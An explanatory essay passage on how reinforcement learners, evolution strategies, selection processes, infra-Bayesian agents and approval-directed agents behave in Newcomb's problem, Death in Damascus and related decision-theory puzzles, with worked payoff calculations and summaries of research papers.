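The learner also needs a rule for turning its estimates into choices. A softmax learner favours the action with the higher estimate, but not completely. With two actions, it one-boxes with probability

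p = 1 / (1 + e^((Q₂ − Q₁)/τ))

where Q₁ is its estimate for one box, Q₂ is its estimate for two, and τ is called the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it almost always takes the action with the higher estimate.

Suppose the learner starts with a strong preference for one box, with Q₁ = 10 and Q₂ = 7. With a temperature of 1, it one-boxes 95% of the time. Let α be 0.2, and suppose that the learner tries each option once per round and always receives exactly the average reward. In the first round, one box earns 9.53 and two boxes earn 14.53, so

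new Q₁ = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9.53 = 9.91

new Q₂ = 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 14.53 = 8.51

The gap between the estimates has shrunk from 3 to 1.4, which lowers the probability of one-boxing to 80%. The predictor takes this into account, so both options are worth less in the second round.

| After round | Estimate for one box | Estimate for two boxes | Probability of one-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
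|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 7.0 | 95% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 80% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 53% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 29% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 15% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8% | 5.4 |

If the rounds continue, the probability of one-boxing approaches 0.7%, and lowering the temperature takes it to zero. A learner that chose its own trials would move toward two-boxing more slowly at first, because it would rarely take both boxes, but taking both would still earn 5 more on average in those trials.

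The trouble arises because the learner draws its action at random from its policy, independently of the forecast, and not because its estimates lag slightly behind the rewards. Each comparison between the two actions therefore holds the contents of the box fixed, as CDT does. The same independence helped in the smoking lesion, where it let a program that tossed a coin learn that smoking was harmless. No policy could change who had the lesion, but in Newcomb's problem the policy determines how often the box is full, and the learner credits neither action with that effect.

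Bell and colleagues leave other kinds of learning algorithm to future work, but it is easy to check the standard update for language models, which adjusts the policy directly and keeps no table of values. In this problem its average effect on the parameter θ is proportional to

(10p − (5 + 10p)) × dp/dθ = −5 × dp/dθ

The policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so its true slope is +5 × dp/dθ. The update has the same size but the opposite sign, because it includes what the learner gains by taking both boxes more often but omits what it loses when the box is full less often.

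### The policies a learner can settle on

The main theorem uses the philosophical idea of ratifiability. Some decision theorists distinguish a decision from the act it leads to, and call a decision ratifiable if the act still looks best to someone who has already made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

Write q_π(a) for the true average reward of action *a* when the agent is following policy π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest q_π. The theorem makes two assumptions about the learner:

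- It is greedy in the limit, so the probability that it takes an action whose estimate is the highest, or as close to the highest as one likes, approaches 1.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit, so if its policy converges to π, its estimates converge to q_π.

If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. The second assumption holds for Q-learning with a separate estimate for each action in each state, if the learner tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable and the environment responds continuously to the policy. It also holds for two similar methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA.

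The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a learner in Newcomb's problem settled on one-boxing 30% of the time. Its estimates would approach 3 for one box and 8 for two, so a learner that is greedy in the limit would one-box with a probability approaching 0%, not 30%. The same contradiction arises for every one-boxing probability *p* above zero. At *p* = 0, the estimates approach 0 and 5, so the learner takes both boxes, which is consistent with *p* = 0. In general, a learner can't settle on a positive probability for a worse action. Nor can it settle on zero for a better one, because if it keeps trying that action, it will eventually find out how good it is.

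That last step requires the learner to keep exploring. A learner that starts with a high estimate for taking one box and never explores receives 10 every time, and never finds out that taking both boxes just once would bring 15. A learner that explores with probability 1/t² on its *t*-th step may also keep one-boxing, since on average it explores fewer than two times in total. If it explored with probability 1/t instead, it would keep exploring forever, and the theorem would apply.

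If the learner doesn't explore forever, Bell and colleagues can prove only that its limiting policy is weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions the policy uses are equally good given that policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, whether that action is one-boxing or two-boxing. If exploration ends early, the learner keeps whatever habit it already has, so one that started with a low estimate for one-boxing could get stuck two-boxing.

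In some problems this doesn't help either. Bell and colleagues describe one with two actions, A and B. If the agent takes A with probability *x*, then A earns 1 − 100 × (x − 1/2)² and B earns 1 less. The best policy takes A 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5. No value-based learner of the kind they study can settle on this policy, however little it explores, because the policy mixes two actions of unequal value. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take A every time, which earns −24.

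Suppose an agent plays a symmetric game against a copy that follows the same policy but makes its own random draws. The policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when the two players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing its policy alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more however often the copy cooperates, so always defecting is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Researchers have since tested whether the language model Kimi K2.6 comes under the same pressure to defect when it trains against copies of itself.

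A ratifiable policy can be a good one. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy and plays the best reply to it, the only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which is also the best the agent can do. In a coordination game where two copies get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ, there are three ratifiable policies: always *a*, always *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3. A learner could end up at always *a*, the best of the three, or stay at always *b*, where switching to *a* looks like a mistake as long as its copy still chooses *b*.

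### Death in Damascus

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. Their example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in the 1970s. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting what the man will do.

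Let survival be worth 10, and let *d* be the probability that the man's policy gives to staying. Death goes to Damascus with the same probability, so the average rewards are:

Staying: 10 × (1 − d)

Fleeing: 10 × d

The policy as a whole: 20 × d × (1 − d)

The two actions are equally good only when *d* is one half. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the only ratifiable policy. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy also has the highest average reward, which is 5.

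An epsilon-greedy learner can't adopt that policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores, and ε shrinks over time. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Damascus currently has the higher estimate. Staying then earns 1 on average and fleeing earns 9, so the estimate for Damascus falls and the one for Aleppo rises until they cross. The man then mostly flees, Death mostly goes to Aleppo, and the rewards are reversed. The learner can stay 90% or 10% of the time, but never 50%, so by the theorem its policy can't converge.

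The agent also does badly while it switches back and forth, and less exploration makes it worse. Its average reward is 1.8 when ε is 0.1 but only about 0.2 when ε is 0.01. Death responds to the agent's policy each day, and on almost every day that policy is predictable. Travel records alone might not reveal this, because they could show that the agent spent half its days in each city, as it would under the best policy.

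The existence of a ratifiable policy also depends on continuity. If Death went to whichever city the agent was more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, no policy would be ratifiable. The agent would do better to flee when *d* is at least one half and to stay when it is lower.

Some philosophers model deliberation as the agent gradually adjusting her beliefs about what she will do, and their models can also fail to settle here. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, took a model that had reconciled EDT with CDT in Newcomb's problem and extended it to unstable problems like this one. Under one plausible account of the "tickle" in such problems, the model gives no firm answer.

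A softmax learner can mix its actions in any proportion, so it has a better chance. Bell and colleagues tested one on an asymmetric version in which fleeing to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to flee two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average. They lowered the temperature at different speeds and counted a run as successful if, after 5,000 steps, the learner's estimate of the value of fleeing was at least 5.5, since a learner that always fled would earn only 5. The learner reliably found the right mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough.

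### The Repellor Problem

Slow cooling doesn't always work, however. Bell and colleagues built the Repellor Problem to show that a softmax learner can also fail to converge. It has three actions, which the learner takes with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃. The average rewards are:

Action 1: π₂ + 8,788 × π₁ × B

Action 2: π₃ + 8,788 × π₂ × B

Action 3: π₁ + 8,788 × π₃ × B

B is (π₁ − 1/4) × (π₂ − 1/4) × (π₃ − 1/4) if all three probabilities are at least 1/4, and zero otherwise.

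The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Near that policy, the term with B gives the largest bonus to whichever action is most common. If the probabilities are 35%, 33% and 32%, the rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner therefore takes the first action more often, which moves it further from that policy.

Once any probability falls to 1/4, the bonus disappears and only the first term of the reward is left. When the actions have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, their rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the third action becomes more common. When the third action dominates, the second is best, and when the second dominates, the first is best again. The learner therefore moves away from the centre and then cycles through the actions. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on any policy here if it uses the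 same learning rate for every action and keeps exploring while its temperature falls to zero.

This problem is contrived, and it is weak evidence of how often learners fail to converge in practice. But learners also seem to fail to converge in much simpler games. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues ran five softmax learners and five epsilon-greedy ones. The epsilon-greedy learners kept switching their favourite move, in cycles that grew longer over time. They conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, and that epsilon-greedy learners never even settle on fixed long-run frequencies for the three moves.

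In this game, the learner benefits from not converging. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the three moves, which loses 3 per game on average. A player who always chose rock would draw every game. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 plays its current favourite move 99% of the time, so it loses only about 0.09 per game, whichever move it favours. The same predictability is harmful in Death in Damascus, where it gets the man killed.

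Even if a learner's policy never converges, the long-run frequencies of its actions may settle down. Bell and colleagues prove a limit on these frequencies in one-state problems, for a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Every action it takes a positive share of the time must earn the same reward when the learner always takes it. In Death in Damascus, either action earns 0 when always taken, so the learner can divide its time between them. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the learner can't alternate between them forever in fixed proportions.

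### Stable mixtures of policies

Researchers in performative reinforcement learning study much the same difficulty. In traffic routing, for example, drivers respond to the routes a system recommends and so change the traffic it was trying to predict. These researchers call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates. For a single decision, performative stability is the same as strong ratifiability.

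In Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability *p*, and finds the opaque box full with the same probability, earns 5 + 5*p* on average. If the chance of a full box stayed at *p*, always taking both boxes would earn 5 + 10*p*, so the policy appears to lose 5*p*. This loss is zero only when *p* is zero, so always two-boxing is stable even though it earns the least.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how much stability a learner can achieve if the environment may respond to its policy in abrupt jumps. The answer involves mixtures of policies, where the learner draws one policy at the start of each episode and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is stable if no single policy would have earned more on average in the environments that the policies in the mixture created.

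Mandal analyses learners that use Hedge, a method that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well. For problems with a single state, his results imply that the mixture of policies such a learner passes through approaches stability, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. A Hedge learner in the Repellor Problem could therefore keep changing its policy forever while its average regret, in this restricted sense, approaches zero.

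With many states, the guarantee is weaker. It accounts for the states that the learner's own policies visit, but not those that a different policy would have reached. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which a learner can meet the weaker standard exactly, while every mixture of policies falls well short of the stronger one. Mixing policies doesn't help one-boxing either, because a mixture in Newcomb's problem has a gap of 5 times its average *p*, which is zero only if it always two-boxes.

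An agent can avoid this problem by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives a method that finds the best policy, not just a stable one, provided that the environment responds smoothly enough to changes in the policy. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) scores policies and already knows the payoffs. It one-boxes whenever one-boxing is the better policy.

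### When the predictor foresees the action itself

So far the predictor has known the probability *p* but not how any particular draw would turn out. Suppose instead that it forecasts the agent's actual choice, including its exploratory choices, and is right 90% of the time. Then the average rewards are:

One box: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Two boxes: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6

These figures don't depend on the policy. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, where Q-learning finds the best policy. The same learner therefore now one-boxes whenever the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, which is Lewis's threshold when the sure sum is half the large one.

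The learner's code is the same in both versions, but its choices match CDT in one and EDT in the other. This may explain why experiments on learning in Newcomb's problem can seem to conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), SARSA learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem came to choose the action with the highest expected utility, as one would expect if the payout followed the action they actually took.

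A predictor could also fall between the two cases, foreseeing the actual choice with probability *m* and otherwise guessing with its own random draw from the agent's policy. One-boxing then earns 10m + 10 × (1 − m) × p, and two-boxing earns 5 + 10 × (1 − m) × p. The difference is 10m − 5 for every *p*, so a Q-learner that keeps exploring will drift towards one-boxing if *m* is above one half and towards two-boxing if it is below.

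Which case applies to a language model depends on whether the predictor has the random numbers used to choose the model's words. A predictor with those numbers and the model's parameters can work out exactly what it will write. With only the parameters, or a thousand sample answers, the predictor can learn the probabilities but not the next draw. Bell and colleagues think this second situation is more realistic for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the distribution.

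The most important factor is whether the predictor foresees exploration. A learner that nearly always one-boxes learns about two-boxing only from rare exploratory choices. If the predictor doesn't foresee those choices, the opaque box is usually full when they happen, so two-boxing looks better than one-boxing. If the predictor does foresee them, the box is usually empty, so two-boxing looks worse.

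The same distinction applies to a model whose forecasts influence the events they describe, as a public forecast of a bank run can. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) compares several ways of training such a model. Some methods adjust each forecast to fit the outcome that followed, ignoring that a different forecast could have led to a different outcome. Under suitable conditions, these methods converge to self-fulfilling forecasts, which are the ratifiable ones for a causal agent. A Q-learner that tries forecasts at random and records their scores will instead find the forecast that scores best given its influence on the outcome, as an evidential agent would. This works because the public reacts to the published forecast, not to the probabilities from which the model drew it.

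Many real predictors have no access to a policy or to random numbers and go by past behaviour. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. One-boxing today then fills the box tomorrow. If the learner keeps track of its previous choice and values tomorrow's reward at a fraction γ of today's, one-boxing gives up 5 now and gains 10γ later, so it learns to one-box if γ is above one half. A learner that treats every round as the same state can't connect tomorrow's full box with today's choice, and it drifts towards two-boxing whatever γ is.

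Self-driving cars are probably closer to this case, because other drivers form their opinions of them over months of encounters. If the company trains its cars on the time and safety of each trip, a car that refuses to yield is slower or less safe on that trip, while thousands of other cars each benefit a little on later trips.

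## Training and selection that score whole policies

The self-driving car company could measure the effect of a reputation for yielding by comparing fleets instead of trips. It could sell yielding cars in one city and assertive cars in another, wait until local drivers knew what to expect, and compare journey times. The result would include the drivers' reactions, which the original experiment left out. Some ways of training and choosing AI systems work like this comparison, and in Newcomb's problem they can favour one-boxing where Q-learning favours two-boxing.

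### The missing term

In the version of the problem that Bell and colleagues use, one-boxing earns r₁ = 10p on average and two-boxing earns r₂ = 5 + 10p, where *p* is the policy's probability of one-boxing. The policy as a whole earns

J(p) = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂ = 5 + 5p

The probability *p* affects J in two ways. It determines how often the agent takes each action, and it also determines how much each action earns. The product rule of calculus gives a separate term for each effect:

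dJ/dp = (r₁ − r₂) + (p × dr₁/dp + (1 − p) × dr₂/dp)

= −5 + (10p + 10 × (1 − p))

= −5 + 10 = +5

The −5 is the effect of one-boxing more often while the chance of a full box stays the same. The +10 is the effect of finding the box full more often, which is worth 10 whichever action the agent then takes. An update that compares actions drawn from a single policy estimates only the −5. Omitting the second term does no harm in an ordinary task, where that term is zero.

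The size of the missing term depends on how well the predictor reads the policy. Aryal and colleagues use a predictor with accuracy *c* that expects one-boxing with probability (2c − 1) × p + 1 − c. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the missing term is then 10 × (2c − 1), and the full slope is

10 × (2c − 1) − 5

This is positive when *c* is above 0.75, which is Lewis's threshold for an evidential agent. Without the missing term, the slope is −5 for every *c*, just as a causal agent two-boxes no matter how good the predictor is.

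### The predictor has to notice the difference

Evolution strategies are training methods that try out changes to a model's parameters instead of comparing its actions. The algorithm makes *n* copies of the model, adds a little random noise to the parameters of each, and runs them all. It then moves the original towards the copies that earned the most:

new θ = θ + α × (1 / (n × σ)) × Σ Rᵢ × εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random direction in which copy *i* differs from the original, σ is the size of the noise, and Rᵢ is the copy's reward. The formula credits the whole reward to the change in parameters, whether the change affected the reward through the copy's actions or through the predictor's response.

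That is enough to recover the missing term only if the predictor examines each copy. Take a model that one-boxes half the time, with one copy that does so 60% of the time and another that does so 40% of the time:

| | Copy that one-boxes 60% of the time | Copy that one-boxes 40% of the time | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads each copy | 8 | 7 | +5 |
| Predictor reads only the original | 7 | 8 | −5 |

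In the bottom row, both copies find the box full half the time, so the one that takes both boxes more often earns more. Evolution strategies therefore have no built-in preference for one-boxing. They favor it only if the noise is added before the prediction and the prediction responds to it, though a rough response is enough. If the predictor sampled ten answers from each copy and filled the box with a probability equal to the fraction that said "one box", the slope would still be +5 on average, but the algorithm would need more runs to estimate it.

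A tournament between separately trained agents works in much the same way, except that the differences between entrants come from their training. If the predictor studies each entrant, an agent that one-boxes 90% of the time averages 9.5 and one that does so 10% of the time averages 5.5. When the entrants play each other, the pairings matter most. Consider a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, and where a share *x* of the entrants always cooperate while the rest always defect. With random pairings, cooperators average 2x − 1 and defectors 2x, so the defectors win. If the organisers instead pair each entrant with a copy of itself with probability *r*, and at random otherwise, the averages are:

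Cooperators: r × 1 + (1 − r) × (2x − 1)

Defectors: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 2x

Cooperators are ahead by 2*r* − 1, so they win if entrants meet their own copies more than half the time. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, where *r* is the relatedness of two animals.

Developers also select policies when they train several models and keep the one that performs best. This works only if the candidates differ in how they treat predictors and the people or programs dealing with them can tell them apart. If a company tests two versions on random customers under one product name, outsiders can respond only to the average. With versions that one-box 60% and 40% of the time, the company gets the figures in the bottom row of the table and wrongly keeps the 40% version. To avoid this, it would need to release each version under its own name for long enough to earn a reputation.

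This kind of selection is also weak. Choosing the best of ten models supplies at most about 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10), after training has made thousands of updates. If those updates have left every candidate one-boxing less than 2% of the time, all the candidates earn between 5.0 and 5.1, and it hardly matters which one the company keeps. Saving copies during training would help more. The average reward of the Q-learner that started out one-boxing 95% of the time fell from 9.8 to 5.4 in five rounds, so a developer who kept the best-scoring copy would keep the one from before training began.

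### Decision theories in a population

Natural selection acts on policies too, because an organism's genes influence how it responds to every signal it might receive. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* shows that the policy with the highest expected reproductive output responds to each signal with the action that has the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it updated its beliefs on the signal and then maximised expected utility.

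This result doesn't rule out agents that ignore what they see, as UDT sometimes requires, because one can choose the best action for each signal separately only if the policy doesn't affect how often the signals arrive. In the transparent-box problem the policy does affect this, since an agent that would leave the $1,000 sees a full box far more often. If agents with more money had more offspring, selection in that environment would favour leaving the $1,000, even though the agent could see it and safely take it. For a similar reason, animals could evolve a tendency to take revenge even when it harms them, if other animals can recognise that tendency and leave them alone.

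Topper (2020) had decision theories compete directly in a simulated evolutionary environment. Topper also reports that FDT performs well on more classical game theory problems, and argues for extending it to human problems.

How well FDT does against CDT in a prisoner's dilemma should depend heavily on whether FDT agents can recognise one another. Suppose half the population follows each theory, and every FDT agent gets a signal of its opponent's theory that is right 60% of the time. If FDT agents cooperate whenever the signal indicates another FDT agent, they average 0.1 each. They would get 0 if they all defected, so FDT recommends cooperating. But CDT agents average 0.4, because FDT agents often mistake them for FDT agents and cooperate. Selection depends on relative payoffs, so the FDT share of the population shrinks even though cooperating makes FDT agents better off. Their share grows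 only if the signal is right more than 75% of the time. If they make up just 10% of the population, the signal has to be right about 92% of the time, which makes it hard for a few FDT agents to spread in a population of mostly CDT agents.

The commenter jacob_cannell objected that Topper's work compared FDT only with CDT and left out EDT, in reply to *Found Paper*, a LessWrong post asking about the work (the gears to ascension, 2023). The omission matters because an evidential agent with a good enough signal would also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The transparent boxes would distinguish EDT from FDT, because an evidential agent takes the visible $1,000.

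Much of the thread is about when to start counting an agent's winnings. Another commenter, JBlack, described a transparent box that holds $1 or $100. If the predictor expects the agent to take a visible $1, it puts in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If it expects the agent to leave a visible $1, it puts in $100 with 99% probability and $1 otherwise. Evidential agents take whatever they see and average $1.99, while FDT agents leave the $1 and average $99. jacob_cannell replied that once the agent sees $1, taking it is worth $1 more than leaving it, and that an evidential agent would commit itself beforehand if it could. A third commenter, Tapatakt, compared this to preferring a bet on rolling a six over a bet on rolling one to five because the first bet does better when a six comes up.

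A selection process starts counting before the agent sees the box, because selection depends on everything the agent earns, including what it earns in the cases where the predictor put in $100. jacob_cannell also argues that FDT's general commitment has to be beneficial across all the environments an agent might face, including some that punish it. This point is harder to dismiss. In a simulation, the programmer chooses those environments.

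Winning such a contest doesn't prove a theory is rational, either. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He defends causal theorists against the argument that one-boxers are richer, and offers a new case in which he thinks a similar argument succeeds against EDT. Tournament scores reflect both opportunities and decisions, so a causal theorist can predict that one-boxers will take over a population and still think each of them chooses badly.

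Selection also does not determine how the winners reason. Evidential reasoning, concern for copies and simple habit can all produce the same cooperation, and they would lead to different behavior only in situations unlike the ones that shaped the population.

### Doing what has worked before

Nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, but the agent can still follow the law of effect, which means repeating the actions that were followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that such an agent ends up following EDT. He notes that the proof is trivial, because the average reward that followed an action in the past is an estimate of the expected reward given that action, which is what EDT maximises. If past one-boxers averaged $990,000 and past two-boxers $11,000, the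 agent takes one box regardless of what caused the difference.

The argument assumes that similar problems recur, that the agent has a record of both choices, and that the link between choices and rewards is the same now as it was then. But a Q-learner also does what has worked, and it drifts towards two-boxing when the predictor knows only its policy. The two results are compatible because they depend on which past problems count as similar. Here is a record from an agent that played 100 rounds one-boxing 90% of the time, and then 100 rounds one-boxing 10% of the time, with exactly average luck:

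| Rounds | Average for one box | Average for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 (box full 90% of the time) | 9 | 14 |
| Last 100 (box full 10% of the time) | 1 | 6 |
| All 200 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in each half of the record, but one-boxing is better overall because most of it happened while the box was usually full. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An agent that pools all 200 rounds will take one box, while an agent that compares only rounds played under the same policy will take both. Both agents follow the law of effect. An evidential agent that knew its own policy would also take both boxes, since its random draw would then give it no further evidence about the box.

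Pooling favors one-boxing only for a while. If the agent now one-boxes 95% of the time, its occasional two-boxing earns 14.5 on average, because the box is nearly always full. After about 1,000 more rounds, two-boxing also has the better average over the whole record.

### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) gave an earlier formal account of tasks whose observations and rewards depend on more than an agent's actions. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history so far. An extended environment also takes the agent itself as an input, so it can simulate the agent and base the reward on what the agent would have done in another situation. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they reach can therefore receive different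 rewards.

In their Tempting Button example, a button appears on 25% of turns. Pushing it earns 1, and not pushing it costs 1. On the other 75% of turns, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button. The agent loses 1 if it would push and gains 1 if it wouldn't. For an agent that pushes with probability *q*, the average reward per turn is

0.25 × (2q − 1) + 0.75 × (1 − 2q) = 0.5 − q

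The full slope is −1, so the best policy is never to push. An update that credits only the actual push follows only the first term, whose slope is +0.5, so it makes pushing more frequent. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per turn, DQN −0.47, A2C −0.50, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, −0.24. By the formula above, these scores correspond to pushing between about 74% and 100% of the time. The researchers argue that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments, and they propose measuring self-reflection by average performance across them.

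### Infra-Bayesian agents

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 comes from infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world they live in. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and takes an average. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities, and it judges each policy by the worst of them. It scores a policy under each possibility as

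λ × E[f] + b

where E[f] is the expected return, λ is a weight, and b is an offset. When an observation rules something out, the agent moves the value of what it ruled out into b instead of discarding it. This keeps the agent's later judgements consistent with its earlier ones. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that knew the rules would still count the $5,000 that a policy of paying was worth on the tails side after the coin had landed heads, and so it should pay.

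In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. At each step, the agent compared a grid of policies, chose the best, and drew an action from it. With these payoffs, the full slope is 10 × (2c − 1) − 1, where c is the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing is the better policy when c is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues tested a range of accuracies, averaging over 1,000 episodes, and the agent chose the best policy throughout.

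However, the agent had nothing to learn, because its designers gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule linking the forecast to its policy. That left no uncertainty requiring worst-case reasoning, so it chose the policy with the highest expected value, and any agent that did the same calculation would have one-boxed.

The comparison with classical learners uses a different task. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it chooses the 0.7 arm. The Bayesian agents start with an estimate of how likely a risky world is, while the infra-Bayesian agent has no such estimate and plans for the worst case. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always pick the arm they think best. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the agent's world minus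 the agent's own expected reward.

| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations. Compared with a Bayesian agent whose expectations were correct, it did no better in a dangerous world and much worse in a safe one. These results support caution when an agent may be wrong about its surroundings, but they aren't evidence for or against one-boxing.

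Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, had earlier discussed what such an agent could learn for itself, in comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Her example was XOR blackmail, repeated many times. Under one hypothesis, termites come with probability 1% whatever the agent does, so an agent that never pays is guaranteed to lose no more than $10,000 on average. Under a rival hypothesis, paying prevents termites. The agent's experience never contradicts this, because a payer gets the letter only when there are no termites. But under the rival hypothesis a letter may not come, so the agent is guaranteed only to lose no more than $1,000,000. An agent that acts on the best guarantee it has therefore learns to refuse, without working out what influences what.

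Kosoy was less optimistic about counterfactual mugging, because nothing an agent observes could teach it that its reward depends on what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. In repeated Newcomb problems, she expected that a learner that gives enough weight to future rewards would one-box if the predictor learns from the learner's past choices, but two-box if the predictor only analyses the learner's source code. Aryal and colleagues' agent one-boxes against a predictor that reads its policy because its designers told it how the prediction depends on that policy. On Kosoy's account, a similar agent that had to learn this dependence from its own rewards would two-box.

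## Training by a grader that scores the agent's choices

Bell and colleagues' learners received whatever the boxes contained as their reward. A language model's reward often comes instead from a grader that scores its answer, sometimes before anyone can see the answer's consequences. To score a choice in a Newcomb-like problem on its merits, the grader has to estimate what the choice was worth, and CDT and EDT can differ on this value as well as on what to choose.

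### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied an agent that always picks the action it expects an overseer to score highest. He uses this "approval-directed" agent, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, as a model of reinforcement learning. He assumes that the overseer scores each action by how much money, or whatever else the designers value, it can be expected to bring, rather than rewarding some actions for their own sake.

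She can work out that expectation in two ways. Write *o* for whatever she observes of the world after the agent has acted:

EDT overseer: score = E[u | a, o]

CDT overseer: score = E[u | do(a), o]

The agent has the same two options when it predicts its score:

EDT agent: choose the *a* with the highest E[score | a]

CDT agent: choose the *a* with the highest E[score | do(a)]

The whole system therefore contains two decision theories, and they may conflict.

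An overseer who accepts causal decision theory has to give scores she considers inaccurate if she wants the agent to choose as she would. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that the opaque box was probably empty, so she accepts that the EDT formula gives the better estimate of what the agent earned. She only objects to using that estimate to choose, which is what the agent would do if she gave it as the score.

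### What the overseer sees

Take the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Suppose first that the overseer waits until the boxes are open and counts the money. Her score is then the payoff itself. Her decision theory makes no difference, because she has nothing left to estimate, so the agent's own theory decides. An EDT agent expects these scores:

One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

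Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

It takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, because it expects 1,000 more from doing so, however likely the box is to be full.

Now suppose the money goes straight into an investment that the overseer never sees, and she learns only which boxes the agent took. An EDT overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A CDT overseer who thinks the box had a 50% chance of being full scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000. In either case the score depends only on the action, and the agent causes it by acting. CDT and EDT agents therefore expect the same scores, and both make the choice that the overseer's theory favours.

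| What the overseer sees | Overseer's theory | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | One box | Two boxes |
| The money | CDT | One box | Two boxes |
| Only the choice | EDT | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes |

Oesterheld proves the general result behind the table. The agent's theory prevails if the overseer observes so much that learning the action wouldn't change her estimate, and the overseer's theory prevails if she bases her estimate on the action alone. One of his examples of the second case is an agent whose choices are correlated with those of other agents too far away for anyone to observe.

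Real graders often fall in between. Suppose the overseer checks the money only some of the time, and the agent can't tell when she will. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer loses 1,000 by one-boxing when she checks and gains 799,000 when she doesn't, so it one-boxes unless she checks more than 799 times in 800. An EDT agent with a CDT overseer one-boxes if she checks more than once in 800. So when the two theories conflict, the agent one-boxes at almost any rate of checking, because EDT's preference for one-boxing is 799 times as large as CDT's preference for two-boxing.

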